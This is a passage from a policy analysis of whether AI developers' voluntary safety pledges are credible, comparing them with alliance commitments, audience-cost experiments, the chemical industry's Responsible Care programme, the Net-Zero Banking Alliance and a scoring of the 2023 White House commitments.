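| Cheap talk | Never | The Dumfries House line about "proportionate responsibility" | Any company can say it |
| Sunk cost | At the start, whatever happens | Red-teaming of a model before release | The company may not do it for the next model |
| Instalment cost | Over time, whatever happens | Salaries of the internal team in the Joint Commitment | The company can stop paying |
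| Reducible cost | At the start, with a refund for performance | A deposit that a safety institute returns when the developer delivers its model (hypothetical) | No published pledge includes one |
| Tied hands | Only after breaking the promise | The public deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring an auditor | Outsiders have to notice and care |

In practice, the Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model is closer to cheap talk than the Joint Commitment's promise to hire an auditor by a certain date. The Seoul promise resembles tied hands in that a company that broke it publicly would presumably face an outcry, but the company judges its own compliance, so outsiders might never see a breach.

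Quek found in his experiments that sunk costs, costs tied to a breach and costs due in instalments made a signal more credible only when they were high. Reducible costs improved credibility even when they were low. If this also holds for companies, not just states, a small refundable deposit could make a developer more credible than a safety budget of the same size. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that both of Fearon's signals affected judgements of resolve, but that leaders with different views on foreign policy differed in how credible they found them. A signal that convinces one technology minister may therefore not convince the next.

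Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four kinds of cost to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They treated Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude as an instalment cost because the company gave up potential revenue. The decision is much stronger evidence than a statement of principles, but it concerned one model at a time when the company had far less revenue to lose.

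### Why half-hearted signals are so common

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with a costly signal and have no reason to send a half-hearted one. In the example above, the government would not believe a company that spent 3, so the company should spend either 6 or nothing. Yet real commitments are often half-hearted. Fearon himself regarded these "partial commitments" as a puzzle, according to Benson's *Constructing International Security* (2012).

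Benson argues that Fearon left out moral hazard. Both the ally and the opponent hear the promise, and a half-hearted promise may keep the ally from provoking a fight. The economist Thomas Schelling had criticised American policy towards Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast, because he thought visible loopholes weaken a threat. Benson replies that this criticism overlooks the effect on the ally.

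A developer could have a similar motive. If it promised a ministry uninterrupted service, the ministry might connect every system to the model, arrange no substitute and blame the developer for the first failure. A more guarded promise would encourage the ministry to keep a second supplier. But this motive explains vague promises about supply better than vague promises about safety, where a developer has more to gain from keeping its freedom.

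Reiter (2025) argues in the *Introduction* to a book on tied hands that states avoid tying their hands, although scholars commonly believe they do tie them, because they want the freedom to stay out of the wrong war. Similarly, a developer may fear being bound to hold back a model while its competitors sell theirs. If Reiter is right, a government should expect developers to routinely leave themselves a way out, even when they fully intend to keep their pledges.

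Some signals also benefit the sender apart from what they communicate. Mobilising troops costs money, but it also improves the chance of winning. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* presents a model that includes both effects and in which bluffing becomes possible. Safety work likewise costs money and benefits the company. A team that tests a model for dangerous behaviour will probably find ordinary defects as well, so an insincere company might pay for the team because it improves the product.

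A weak commitment may also come from divided opinion. Benson mentions President Truman's weak financial support for the Chinese Nationalists in the late 1940s. Truman wanted to abandon them because they were losing the civil war, but he had to placate their supporters in Washington. The wording of a developer's pledge may similarly be a compromise between its safety staff and its investors.

### When ambiguity restrains and when it hides an exit

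An ambiguous assurance is a promise worded so that several later courses of action would be consistent with it. States regularly make such promises. Benson counted 259 alliances between 1816 and 2000 that were meant to deter threats to an ally. In 74, the signatories promised to defend the ally whatever happened, in 139 they promised to help only if an outsider started the conflict, and in 46 they took on no automatic obligation to fight.

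The 1954 treaty between the United States and the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan belongs to the ambiguous group. It covered Taiwan, the nearby Pescadores and "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement". This left it unclear whether the treaty covered the offshore island of Quemoy, which fit the American aim of not being dragged into a war. Skirmishes around the offshore islands were frequent and hard to monitor, so Washington could not easily have established who had started one.

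The two governments also exchanged secret notes stipulating that the United States alone would decide whether to help. Meanwhile, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state spoke in public as if they would readily use nuclear weapons against China. They hid from China that the United States could decline to help, but the ally relying on the promise had that condition in writing. A developer with an undisclosed option, by contrast, hides its way out from the government that relies on it.

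In his own theory, Benson defines ambiguity as a public promise to help with some probability. A state can make such a promise by leaving the decision to an outside body whose verdict nobody knows when the parties sign. A developer could do the same by agreeing to let a government safety institute decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. The developer would not know the verdict in advance, but it also couldn't choose one to suit itself.

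The Seoul text leaves the decision to the company, which makes the uncertainty worse for a government than a fixed probability of abandonment would. A company that decides after looking at the market is more likely to judge its model safe enough when a competitor has just released a stronger one. Its other competitors will probably be hurrying then too, so governments may lose several companies' restraint at once.

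An escape clause is a stated condition under which the promising party may suspend or change its promise. It can make an agreement stronger. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled trade agreements between governments that might later come under unexpected pressure at home to protect an industry. In their model, agreements with an escape clause last longer, provided that a government accepts a penalty, agreed in advance, for using it. They also expect such agreements to be easier to reach, because states sign more readily when the division of the gains is not fixed for ever.

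The cost of temporarily leaving a pledge determines whether a developer leaves only in emergencies. Suppose that keeping the pledge costs a developer 1 unit in an ordinary quarter and 10 in a quarter when a competitor releases a much stronger model. If leaving costs 4, the developer will keep the pledge in ordinary quarters and leave in the emergency. If leaving costs nothing, it will leave every time. If leaving costs 12, it will always stay, but a developer that expects many emergencies may refuse to sign.

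A price is even more useful when only the party making the promise knows how much pressure it is under. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) studies trade agreements in which governments have this kind of private knowledge. A developer could similarly claim that competition had left it no choice, and officials would have trouble checking. If the developer had to pay 4 to make that claim, its willingness to pay would be some evidence that the claim was true.

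Some safety frameworks contain escape clauses, but the pledges set no comparable penalty for using them. The Seoul signatories only have to publish a change and give their reasons. Publication is still useful because a legislature that learns of a weaker threshold in March can reconsider its bill in April. Without a duty to give notice, a company could use an escape clause before outsiders knew that its condition had been met, and a clause in a public document would then conceal the company's exit. The governments in Rosendorff and Milner's model also leave only temporarily and then resume their obligations. A right to suspend testing for 90 days would be much closer to their clause than a right to rewrite the testing policy.

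### When the private position contradicts the public one

Governments often prefer to make threats and promises in private. According to Trager, in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, the political scientist Shuhei Kurizaki showed that states make private threats to avoid arousing public feeling in the country they are threatening. A leader who gives in to a private threat does not have to defend the retreat to angry voters. According to *Audience cost*, an encyclopedia article, Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that secret agreements between adversaries can lead to lasting peace if the leader who initiates them faces opposition at home to the terms.

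These arguments suggest that an AI developer may sometimes have an honest reason to speak privately. For example, it might tell a safety institute about a security weakness that it could not publish without helping thieves. But secrecy also removes the audience cost of breaking a promise. If a developer privately promises a minister early access and doesn't provide it, customers and investors can't punish the developer because they don't know about the promise.

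Private statements can still be informative. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager discusses a case in which Germany told Russia its position through diplomatic channels, without staking its reputation before the German public or making any explicit sacrifice. Trager explains that such statements have influence because the state that hears one can prepare for a conflict, for example by striking first or changing its alliances. Even a private threat therefore carries a risk for the state that makes it.

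Signalling theory gives officials a way to weigh what executives tell them privately. If an executive says that the company will drop its pledge as soon as a competitor releases a similar model, officials have good reason to believe it, because the admission makes the law that the company wants to avoid more likely. A promise to keep the pledge whatever happens carries no such risk, so it is more cheap talk.

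A government benefits from a private promise that is firmer than the developer's public one, but the benefit won't last long if the promise depends on two people's memory of a meeting. A developer can also promise several governments priority access to the same model, and those governments may not discover the conflict until the model is released.

When officials know that a company's private position is weaker than its public pledge, they can protect themselves by drafting a law or finding another supplier. But sharing the secret is also a form of entrapment, because if the private conversation comes out, a minister who kept praising the pledge will have to explain why they did not tell parliament. The minister's silence leaves the legislature and other governments relying on a promise that the minister no longer trusts.

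If the company tells no government about its plan, officials will underestimate the chance that it will abandon its pledge. Once they realise that such plans exist, they will also overestimate the chance for companies that don't have one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one developer in four has a private plan that gives it a 40% chance of dropping its pledge, while the chance for the other three is 4%. Officials who can't tell them apart should put the chance at 13% for each.

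The government in the earlier calculation would lose 20 from abandonment and could insure against it for 2, so its limit is a 10% chance of abandonment, and 13% is above that. Its officials would rely on the three sincere developers if they could identify them, but they can't, so they legislate against all four. The sincere developers therefore have an interest in proving that they have no such plan, for instance by letting an outside auditor read their board papers.

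### What models of AI development add

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies signalling theory to how AI developers try to show that their work benefits society. Her starting point is that a company's explicit promise to behave ethically signals ethical intent only if companies that make such promises reliably behave better than those that don't. Outsiders may learn as much from anything else they can see, including what a company leaves unsaid, as from the promise.

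Rosenstock recognises that companies can send cheap signals without changing their conduct, but that costly ones may be incompatible with competitive success. In the laboratory example, a price of 6 kept the insincere company out, but it would also drive out a sincere company whose rivals paid nothing and undercut it. She also raises the problem of gaming, since developers who know that officials look for an external auditor have a reason to hire an undemanding one. Her paper offers a framework but no data, so it can't show how often either problem occurs.

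*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) formally models two developers racing for a large prize. In each round, a developer works either safely, which costs money and proceeds at speed 1, or unsafely, which costs nothing and proceeds at a higher speed, s. But an unsafe winner has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing all its benefits. The developers belong to a population whose members tend to copy the strategies that have earned the most.

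If both developers work unsafely, they reach the prize s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both are better off working unsafely when s(1 − p) is greater than 1. A single developer has another reason to work unsafely, because it can beat a safe competitor and take the whole prize. In the model, unsafe work spreads through the population whenever 3s(1 − p) is greater than 1. When s(1 − p) is between 1/3 and 1, developers would be better off if both worked safely, but competition leads them to work unsafely. The table shows the results when unsafe work is one and a half times as fast.

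| Chance of disaster | Better for the developers together | What spreads without sanctions | What spreads with voluntary commitments and effective punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work | Unsafe work by developers that openly refuse to commit |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work | Safe work, at the lower risks by developers that commit and punish cheats |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work | Safe work, mostly without a commitment |

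Han and colleagues then let developers agree in advance to work safely. Developers may refuse and take risks without punishment, but if one agrees and then works unsafely, its competitor or an outside institution can slow it down. They compared this with punishing all unsafe work, which suppressed risk-taking even when the risk was low and the developers would gain from it. Punishing only those who broke a commitment avoided this and produced more safe work in the middle range, where the developers needed it.

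The result depends on the punishment. Some developers that committed and then worked unsafely survived when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat. Safe work was also less common in the middle range when an institution imposed a weaker penalty. Han and colleagues conclude that a voluntary commitment needs enforcement to be effective, but the pledges governments have accepted since 2023 have no stated penalties. Their paper therefore supports commitments that companies may refuse to make but cannot break without penalty, which differs from the Joint Commitment.

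The 33% figure is also no guide to the risk a government should tolerate. In the model, a careless developer loses its own benefits in a disaster, but no one outside the race is harmed. If a real AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would be people outside the race with no share in the prize.

The model also leaves out developers that change course. Each strategy is fixed, so a developer that cheats does so from the first round, and its competitor can punish it in later rounds. A company that worked safely for years while privately planning to stop doing so just before the prize would look the same as a sincere one until it was too late to punish it.

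## How often promises are kept: alliances in war, survey experiments and industry programmes

AI safety pledges are too few and too recent to show how often companies keep such promises under pressure. Military alliances and industry programmes have much longer records, and political scientists have used surveys to measure how the public reacts when a leader breaks a promise.

### How often allies fight when war comes

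Published estimates of how often states honour their alliances in war range from about a quarter to three-quarters. Alan Ned Sabrosky published one of the first statistical counts in 1980, covering 1816 to 1965. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a review for Norway's defence research establishment, gives his result as 27%, but as 20% in a footnote. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) found a rate of 74.5% for the years up to the end of the Second World War.

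Most of that gap comes from how the studies define a kept promise. Sabrosky asked whether a state joined its ally's war. Leeds and her co-authors first read the treaty to see what the state had promised and whether the war met the treaty's conditions. For example, two states might promise only to stay neutral if the other goes to war. If one is attacked and the other stays out, Sabrosky would count the alliance as a failure, even though the second state kept its promise. A state also breaks no promise by staying out of a war that its treaty doesn't cover.

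In *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) applied the newer method to the years from 1816 to 2003 and found a lower fulfilment rate of 50%. The rate was 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards. For defence pacts, in which states promise to help an ally that is attacked, it was 41% over the whole period.

Storm also quotes a rate of 13.95% for defence pacts without giving its period. It appears to cover the years since 1945, because she lists 43 occasions in those years when a war activated an alliance, and six honoured commitments out of 43 is 13.95%. She lists another 59 occasions before 1945. The rate across all 102 cases is 41.18%, or 42 honoured commitments, which leaves 36 out of 59 before 1945, or 61%.

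| Study | Period | What counts as keeping the promise | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Joining the ally's war | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Doing what the treaty specified | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all treaties | 1816–2003 | Doing what the treaty specified | 50% (66% before 1945, 22% after) |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1816–2003 | Fighting beside the ally | 41% (about 61% before 1945, 14% after) |

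The fall after 1945 is less alarming than it looks, because the sample is so small that a few treaties and coding decisions have a large effect. The Arab League appears seven times in Storm's list of later cases, each time as a violation. One is the Gulf War of 1991, although Egypt, Syria and Saudi Arabia fought for Kuwait against Iraq, a fellow member. In the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, the United States had defence commitments to both sides under two treaties. It could not have fought for one without fighting against the other, and the data include two American violations.

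Berkemeier and Fuhrmann also required an ally to take part in the war, which meant sending at least 1,000 troops or losing at least 100 in battle. They therefore count the United States as having violated its treaty with the Nationalist government on Taiwan during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, because American troops did not join the fighting. The United States did supply howitzers and air-to-air missiles, and the missiles helped to end a Chinese blockade of the Nationalist-held offshore islands. American forces also convoyed supply boats. The treaty required the United States only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", which it arguably did.

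In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) updated the data, tried several sets of coding rules and reached a middle estimate, that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances activated by war over two hundred years. They too found lower reliability after the Second World War, particularly in alliances of several states, but attributed the low figure for those alliances to a small number of closely related cases.

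Two-thirds is probably the best single estimate of how often alliance promises are kept in war, but a government can't treat it as the chance that an AI developer will keep a pledge. The alliance research does show how much depends on wording. Researchers with the full treaty text and decades of hindsight still disagree about whether the United States kept its word in 1958. Officials will find it even harder to decide whether a developer kept a promise to withhold any model that exceeds a threshold the developer set itself.

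### Why doubtful promises are tested more often

These figures cover only alliances that a war activated, and wars do not activate alliances at random. An aggressor who expects an ally to fight may not attack, so the most reliable alliances would seldom enter the data. According to Storm, war tested only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003, compared with 53% in the earlier period. Only five of America's nineteen defence alliances were tested in this way after 1945, and NATO was not among them. NATO did invoke its mutual defence clause after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the data cover only wars between states.

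An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 80 of 100 alliances are firm and would hold 95% of the time, while the other 20 are doubtful and would hold 30% of the time. Aggressors attack 5% of the firm alliances and half of the doubtful ones.

| | Alliances | Chance of holding | Attacked | Honoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 80 | 95% | 4 | 3.8 |
| Doubtful | 20 | 30% | 10 | 3.0 |
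| Total | 100 | 82% on average | 14 | 6.8, or 49% |

In the example, the average alliance would hold 82% of the time, but a researcher who counted only the wars would report that alliances hold about half the time.

The real bias may be smaller. *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation* examined disputes that challengers started against members of defensive alliances, using recent shifts in military power as a sign that a challenger had changed its estimate of an alliance's reliability. Less reliable alliances deterred fewer disputes, but the disputes that did occur were less likely to escalate, possibly because a state gives way sooner when it doubts that its ally will come. The statistics count only wars, so they would miss many cases in which a state doubted its ally and made concessions instead of fighting.

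This selection effect should be weaker for safety pledges. An aggressor can choose the weakest alliance to attack, but a competitor that releases a stronger AI model puts every other developer under pressure at once, however firm their pledges are. A record of which developers held back a model after such a release would be a fairer sample than the alliance data. But it could miss broken promises, since outsiders would notice one only if they knew what the developer had found in its own tests.

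### When allies fail

Most research on broken alliances points to changed circumstances. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found that states kept about 75% of their commitments. They were more likely to violate a treaty when their power or their policymaking process had changed since they signed it. Major powers and non-democracies also broke commitments more often.

Nieman and Gibler, writing for IGCC, a University of California institute that studies international conflict, argue that an alliance's reliability depends on its geopolitical setting and how much opportunity its members have to renege, not on shared values or domestic institutions such as democracy. If they are right, a government can learn more by asking what a developer could gain from breaking a pledge this year than whether its executives share the government's values.

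### How often alliances draw states into wars

Statistics on entrapment are scarcer, and the best-known ones cover only the United States. *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (Beckley, 2015) identifies five episodes since 1948 in which formal alliances may have drawn the country into conflict: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Beckley argues that even in these five, American leaders had other important reasons to act, or the alliance helped to limit the fighting. He also counts at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which the United States restrained an ally or reneged on a commitment.

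According to Lind (2016) in *Article Review 52*, the five episodes covered 18 of the 188 militarised disputes in Beckley's data, just under 10%. Lind objected that Beckley had closely examined only those 18. Beckley classified the other 170, including the Korean War, as disputes in which Washington pursued its own interests. But American officials in 1950 worried that staying out of Korea would discredit the United States with its allies in Europe and endanger Japan. In Lind's view, a state that fights to preserve its alliances is entangled even if its leaders have come to regard those alliances as a national interest.

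Lind also thought a simple count misleading. Beckley's five episodes include Vietnam, and if Korea and the crises over Berlin and Cuba belong with them, the list contains America's worst wars of the Cold War and the times it came closest to nuclear war. A 10% rate of entanglement is therefore not reassuring. It is also unclear whether the rate applies to weaker states, which have less freedom to refuse.

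Beckley credits part of America's good record to loopholes in its treaties and to the conflicting demands of its many allies. A government can copy both methods by attaching conditions to its support and dealing with several developers. However, officials seldom mention any conditions when they praise a company's safety record at a signing ceremony.

### What happens to leaders who break their word

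Michael Tomz measured audience costs directly in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). More than a thousand American adults read about an invented crisis in which one country invaded another. Some read that the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president threatened to push back the invaders by force but did nothing when the invasion continued. American troops stayed home in both versions, so any difference in approval came from the empty threat.

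Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher among people who read about the empty threat. Tomz varied other details, such as the invader's motive and military strength, and found a penalty under a wide range of conditions. The penalty was larger when the president had gone further before backing down, and among politically active respondents. People who disapproved tended to say it was because the president had damaged the country's reputation or his own.

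A president can reduce the penalty for backing down by explaining the decision. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found that respondents punished a president much less when he justified the retreat by saying that new information had changed his assessment. Other politicians' reactions also mattered, while the president's party made little difference.

This is the more important of the two results for AI pledges. Developers almost always have new information to cite, because each model comes with new test results and competitors keep releasing new models. If a plausible explanation halved the penalty, it would weaken a promise as much as an even chance of escaping notice did in the earlier example of the insincere company. Officials could ask a developer to say in advance what kind of evidence would justify changing a pledge, which would make it harder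 for the company to invent a reason afterwards.

Precise wording may have a similar effect. Students in Leppo's survey experiment expected a state's reputation to suffer more if it broke a precisely worded alliance than if it broke a vague one.

Respondents may also have disliked the threat itself, not only the failure to carry it out. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the two reactions and found that part of the public punishes a president for threatening force at all. A developer's audience may be divided in the same way. Some investors may never have wanted the company to promise to withhold a profitable model and would be relieved if it broke that promise.

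### Why leaders prefer ambiguity

Respondents in the experiments all learn of the broken threat and give an opinion straight away, but historical cases are less tidy. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Jack Snyder (not Glenn Snyder, whose theory of alliances appeared earlier) and Erica Borghard (2011) examined crises since 1945 and found little sign that audience costs had shaped them. Leaders mostly avoided clear public threats because they wanted to remain flexible. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said.

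Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs* (2012) after examining about a dozen great-power crises. He found hardly any in which one government prevailed because the other saw that its rival could not back down in front of its own public.

These findings are consistent with Tomz's. People may dislike broken threats, and leaders may avoid making clear threats for that reason. Crises in which a leader made a clear threat and then abandoned it would be rare, so historians would find few examples of punishment. By the same logic, a vague safety pledge may show that executives take the penalty for breaking a clear one seriously. But a company also faces the smallest penalty for dropping a vague pledge, which is a problem for a government that relies on it.

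### Customers, staff and investors are not voters

Voters in these experiments judge a leader who acts on their behalf, and they lose nothing by expressing disapproval. A company's audiences have other interests and often have to give something up to act on their disapproval.

A customer who disapproves of a developer has to switch to another product, whose maker may have weaker safeguards. Few customers read safety frameworks, so many would not know that the developer had broken a promise.

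Employees know more, and they have more power because a developer can't easily replace its researchers. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within days. The threat was a far heavier sanction than 16 points of disapproval, but the staff used it to restore a chief executive rather than to enforce a safety promise. Many also owned shares whose value depended on the company's success.

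Investors are the least like voters. A fund may sell its shares if it expects a broken promise to bring lawsuits or new regulation, or buy more if it expects the breach to raise revenue. The experiments therefore support only the claim that many people dislike inconsistency when they learn about it. They can't show that a company's audience would react strongly enough to make an otherwise profitable breach unprofitable.

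### Responsible Care

Industry programmes offer a closer comparison, because they involve companies that promised to behave better than the law required. Economists and management scholars have studied one of them, the chemical industry's Responsible Care, for more than two decades. The American industry association adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak from a Union Carbide subsidiary's plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members had to accept codes of practice in areas such as pollution and plant safety. For more than a decade, they needed no outside certification and faced no penalty for ignoring the codes.

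King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether membership made a difference by comparing the toxic chemical releases that members and non-members reported from 1987 to 1996. American law requires factories to report these releases every year. King and Lenox weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. The companies that joined also tended to pollute more for their size and sector, which suggests that some wanted the programme's reputation without its costs.

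That comparison is uncertain, because companies that join may differ from those that don't in ways that also affect pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used statistical methods to separate the effect of joining from those differences. Between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, relative to comparable plants whose owners had not joined. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of reductions.

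The reason membership would increase pollution is less clear. Members may have felt safe from new regulation and from their neighbours' criticism, and so spent less on pollution control. If so, regulators and neighbours were relying on the programme just as governments now rely on safety pledges, and their reliance made the pollution worse.

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite effect on accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident at a plant by about two-thirds, although nobody outside the companies was certifying compliance at the time. An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on people outside the plant. This difference could explain why members kept the programme's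 promises on accidents but not on pollution.

Safety pledges also include some promises that serve a company's own interests and some that don't. The chemical industry's record gives governments some reason to trust a developer to guard its models against theft, but much less reason to trust it to withhold a dangerous model.

### When self-policing works

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies follow through on a promise to police themselves. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lighter penalties to companies that looked for and reported their own violations, and some plants publicly committed to doing so. Short and Toffel then checked which of those plants improved.

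Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

Their result on threats complicates the case for pressure, because a regulator that forces a company into a promise may get one that the company never meant to keep. Regular inspection of the whole industry avoids this problem and also reassures each company that its competitors are not cheating. The Commerce Department's export controls on Mythos and Fable showed that the US government can threaten a company, but in 2026 no US law gives inspectors a routine right to examine every developer's safety work.

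The chemical industry began to require outside certification under Responsible Care after 2002. Evidence from other programmes suggests that outside audits can help. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management under which outside auditors certify each facility. Certified American facilities reduced their toxic emissions faster than comparable uncertified ones.

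The reliability of an audit depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Normally, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditor and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Inspectors repeated some measurements, and auditors later earned more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution.

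The Joint Commitment of September 2026 resembles Gujarat's old system because each developer hires its own auditor. Gujarat's auditors were also outside professionals, but their honesty improved mostly after the regulator changed who selected and checked them. A reputable firm may still do honest work, especially if it has many other clients.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

A voluntary programme can also end because its members leave together. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and United Nations support. Members promised to align their lending with net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 and to set interim targets, usually for 2030. Membership later passed 140.

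Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December 2024. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase followed, and by 7 January 2025 the six largest American banks had all left. Republican politicians had attacked the alliance for years, some had suggested it broke competition law, and Donald Trump was about to return to the presidency. Large Canadian and Japanese banks left over the next few months. The remaining members voted in April to relax its temperature goal, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer. The alliance suspended its activities in August and closed on 3 October 2025.

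Each departure made the next one easier. The first bank to leave risked being singled out for abandoning its climate promise, but the sixth could point to five others. Staying also became riskier, because the remaining members faced the political attacks with fewer allies and might lose business to banks that had left. Governments usually hope a joint pledge will have the opposite effect, by making each signatory ashamed to leave first.

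The departing banks generally said that they would keep their own climate targets, so leaving the alliance did not necessarily mean abandoning every promise. It is also doubtful that membership had changed their behaviour much. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used detailed records of bank lending in Europe and found that banks with net-zero commitments did not cut their lending to polluting companies more than banks without them. If the promises had changed little, their collapse did little direct damage. It did more harm to any government that had put off regulating bank lending because it expected the alliance to make regulation unnecessary.

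### What transfers to a handful of AI developers

None of these rates can be used as p, the probability of abandonment in the earlier calculation. The alliance figures describe what happens once a war has begun, whereas p also depends on whether the pledge is tested. Suppose there is a 30% chance in a given year that a competitor's release puts real pressure on a pledge, and that a pledge under pressure fails one time in three, as alliances do on the newest estimate. The chance of abandonment that year is then 10%. Both inputs are guesses for AI, but separating them helps because officials can often judge competitive pressure better than a company's character.

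The small number of AI developers is an advantage in some ways. A chemical company could neglect its promises unnoticed among hundreds of others, but journalists and researchers follow every major model release. The American nuclear industry is a more hopeful comparison. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how it raised standards, largely because every company knew that another accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry. But the institute also had the backing of a federal regulator that could close plants. And unlike AI developers, which compete fiercely, the nuclear companies seldom competed for the same customers, so none could gain much by cutting corners before the others did.

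With so few companies, each departure also matters more. The banking alliance survived for nine months after losing the six largest American banks because more than a hundred members remained. If two of the six companies in the Joint Commitment left, the other four would be competing against a third of the original group. The banks' experience suggests that politicians may press companies to leave. A developer could drop a pledge to a British institute because politicians in Washington opposed it, even if the company wanted to keep it.

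Researchers could test Responsible Care only because the law required both members and non-members to report the same emissions. There is no comparable public record of dangerous behaviour in AI models, and most of the leading American developers have signed the same pledges, which leaves few companies to compare them with. It is therefore hard to tell from the available figures whether the pledges have changed the companies' conduct. A law requiring standard reports of test results and incidents would start to create such a record, even if it left every safety decision to the companies.

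*International reputation and alliance portfolios* finds that states with unreliable allies diversify their alliances to reduce the risk of being abandoned. A government can likewise buy from several AI developers, so that if it loses one product, another developer can replace it. Diversifying works less well for safety promises, because the public is still in danger if five developers withhold a dangerous model and a sixth releases it.

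## AI companies' conduct measured against their safety pledges

The evidence on AI safety pledges consists mostly of what companies choose to publish about themselves and the changes they make to their own policies, because there are no public reports like the emissions data used in the Responsible Care studies.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that joined the 2023 White House commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the White House text. For example, the commitment to guard unreleased models became three questions: whether the company stores its model weights securely, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it.

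A company received a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the phrase described. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled its own score by deciding what to publish. Two of the researchers separately marked all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement, since the White House had never specified, for example, what would count as protecting children.

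The mean score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which joined a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%.

| Commitment | Average score | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Several companies scored full marks because they make no audio or image models |
| Public reporting | 64% | All sixteen reported what their models can do, but only five published safety evaluations |
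| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed tests covering every risk named in the text |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens to understand the technology |
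| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The two figures for model-weight security come from an inconsistency over Palantir, a data-analysis company. The introduction lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points, but the detailed table gives it all three, and no other company received more than two. The average is 22.9% if the table is right and about 17% if the introduction is right. The overall mean, which Wang and colleagues give as 52% in the abstract of the published version, is almost the same either way.

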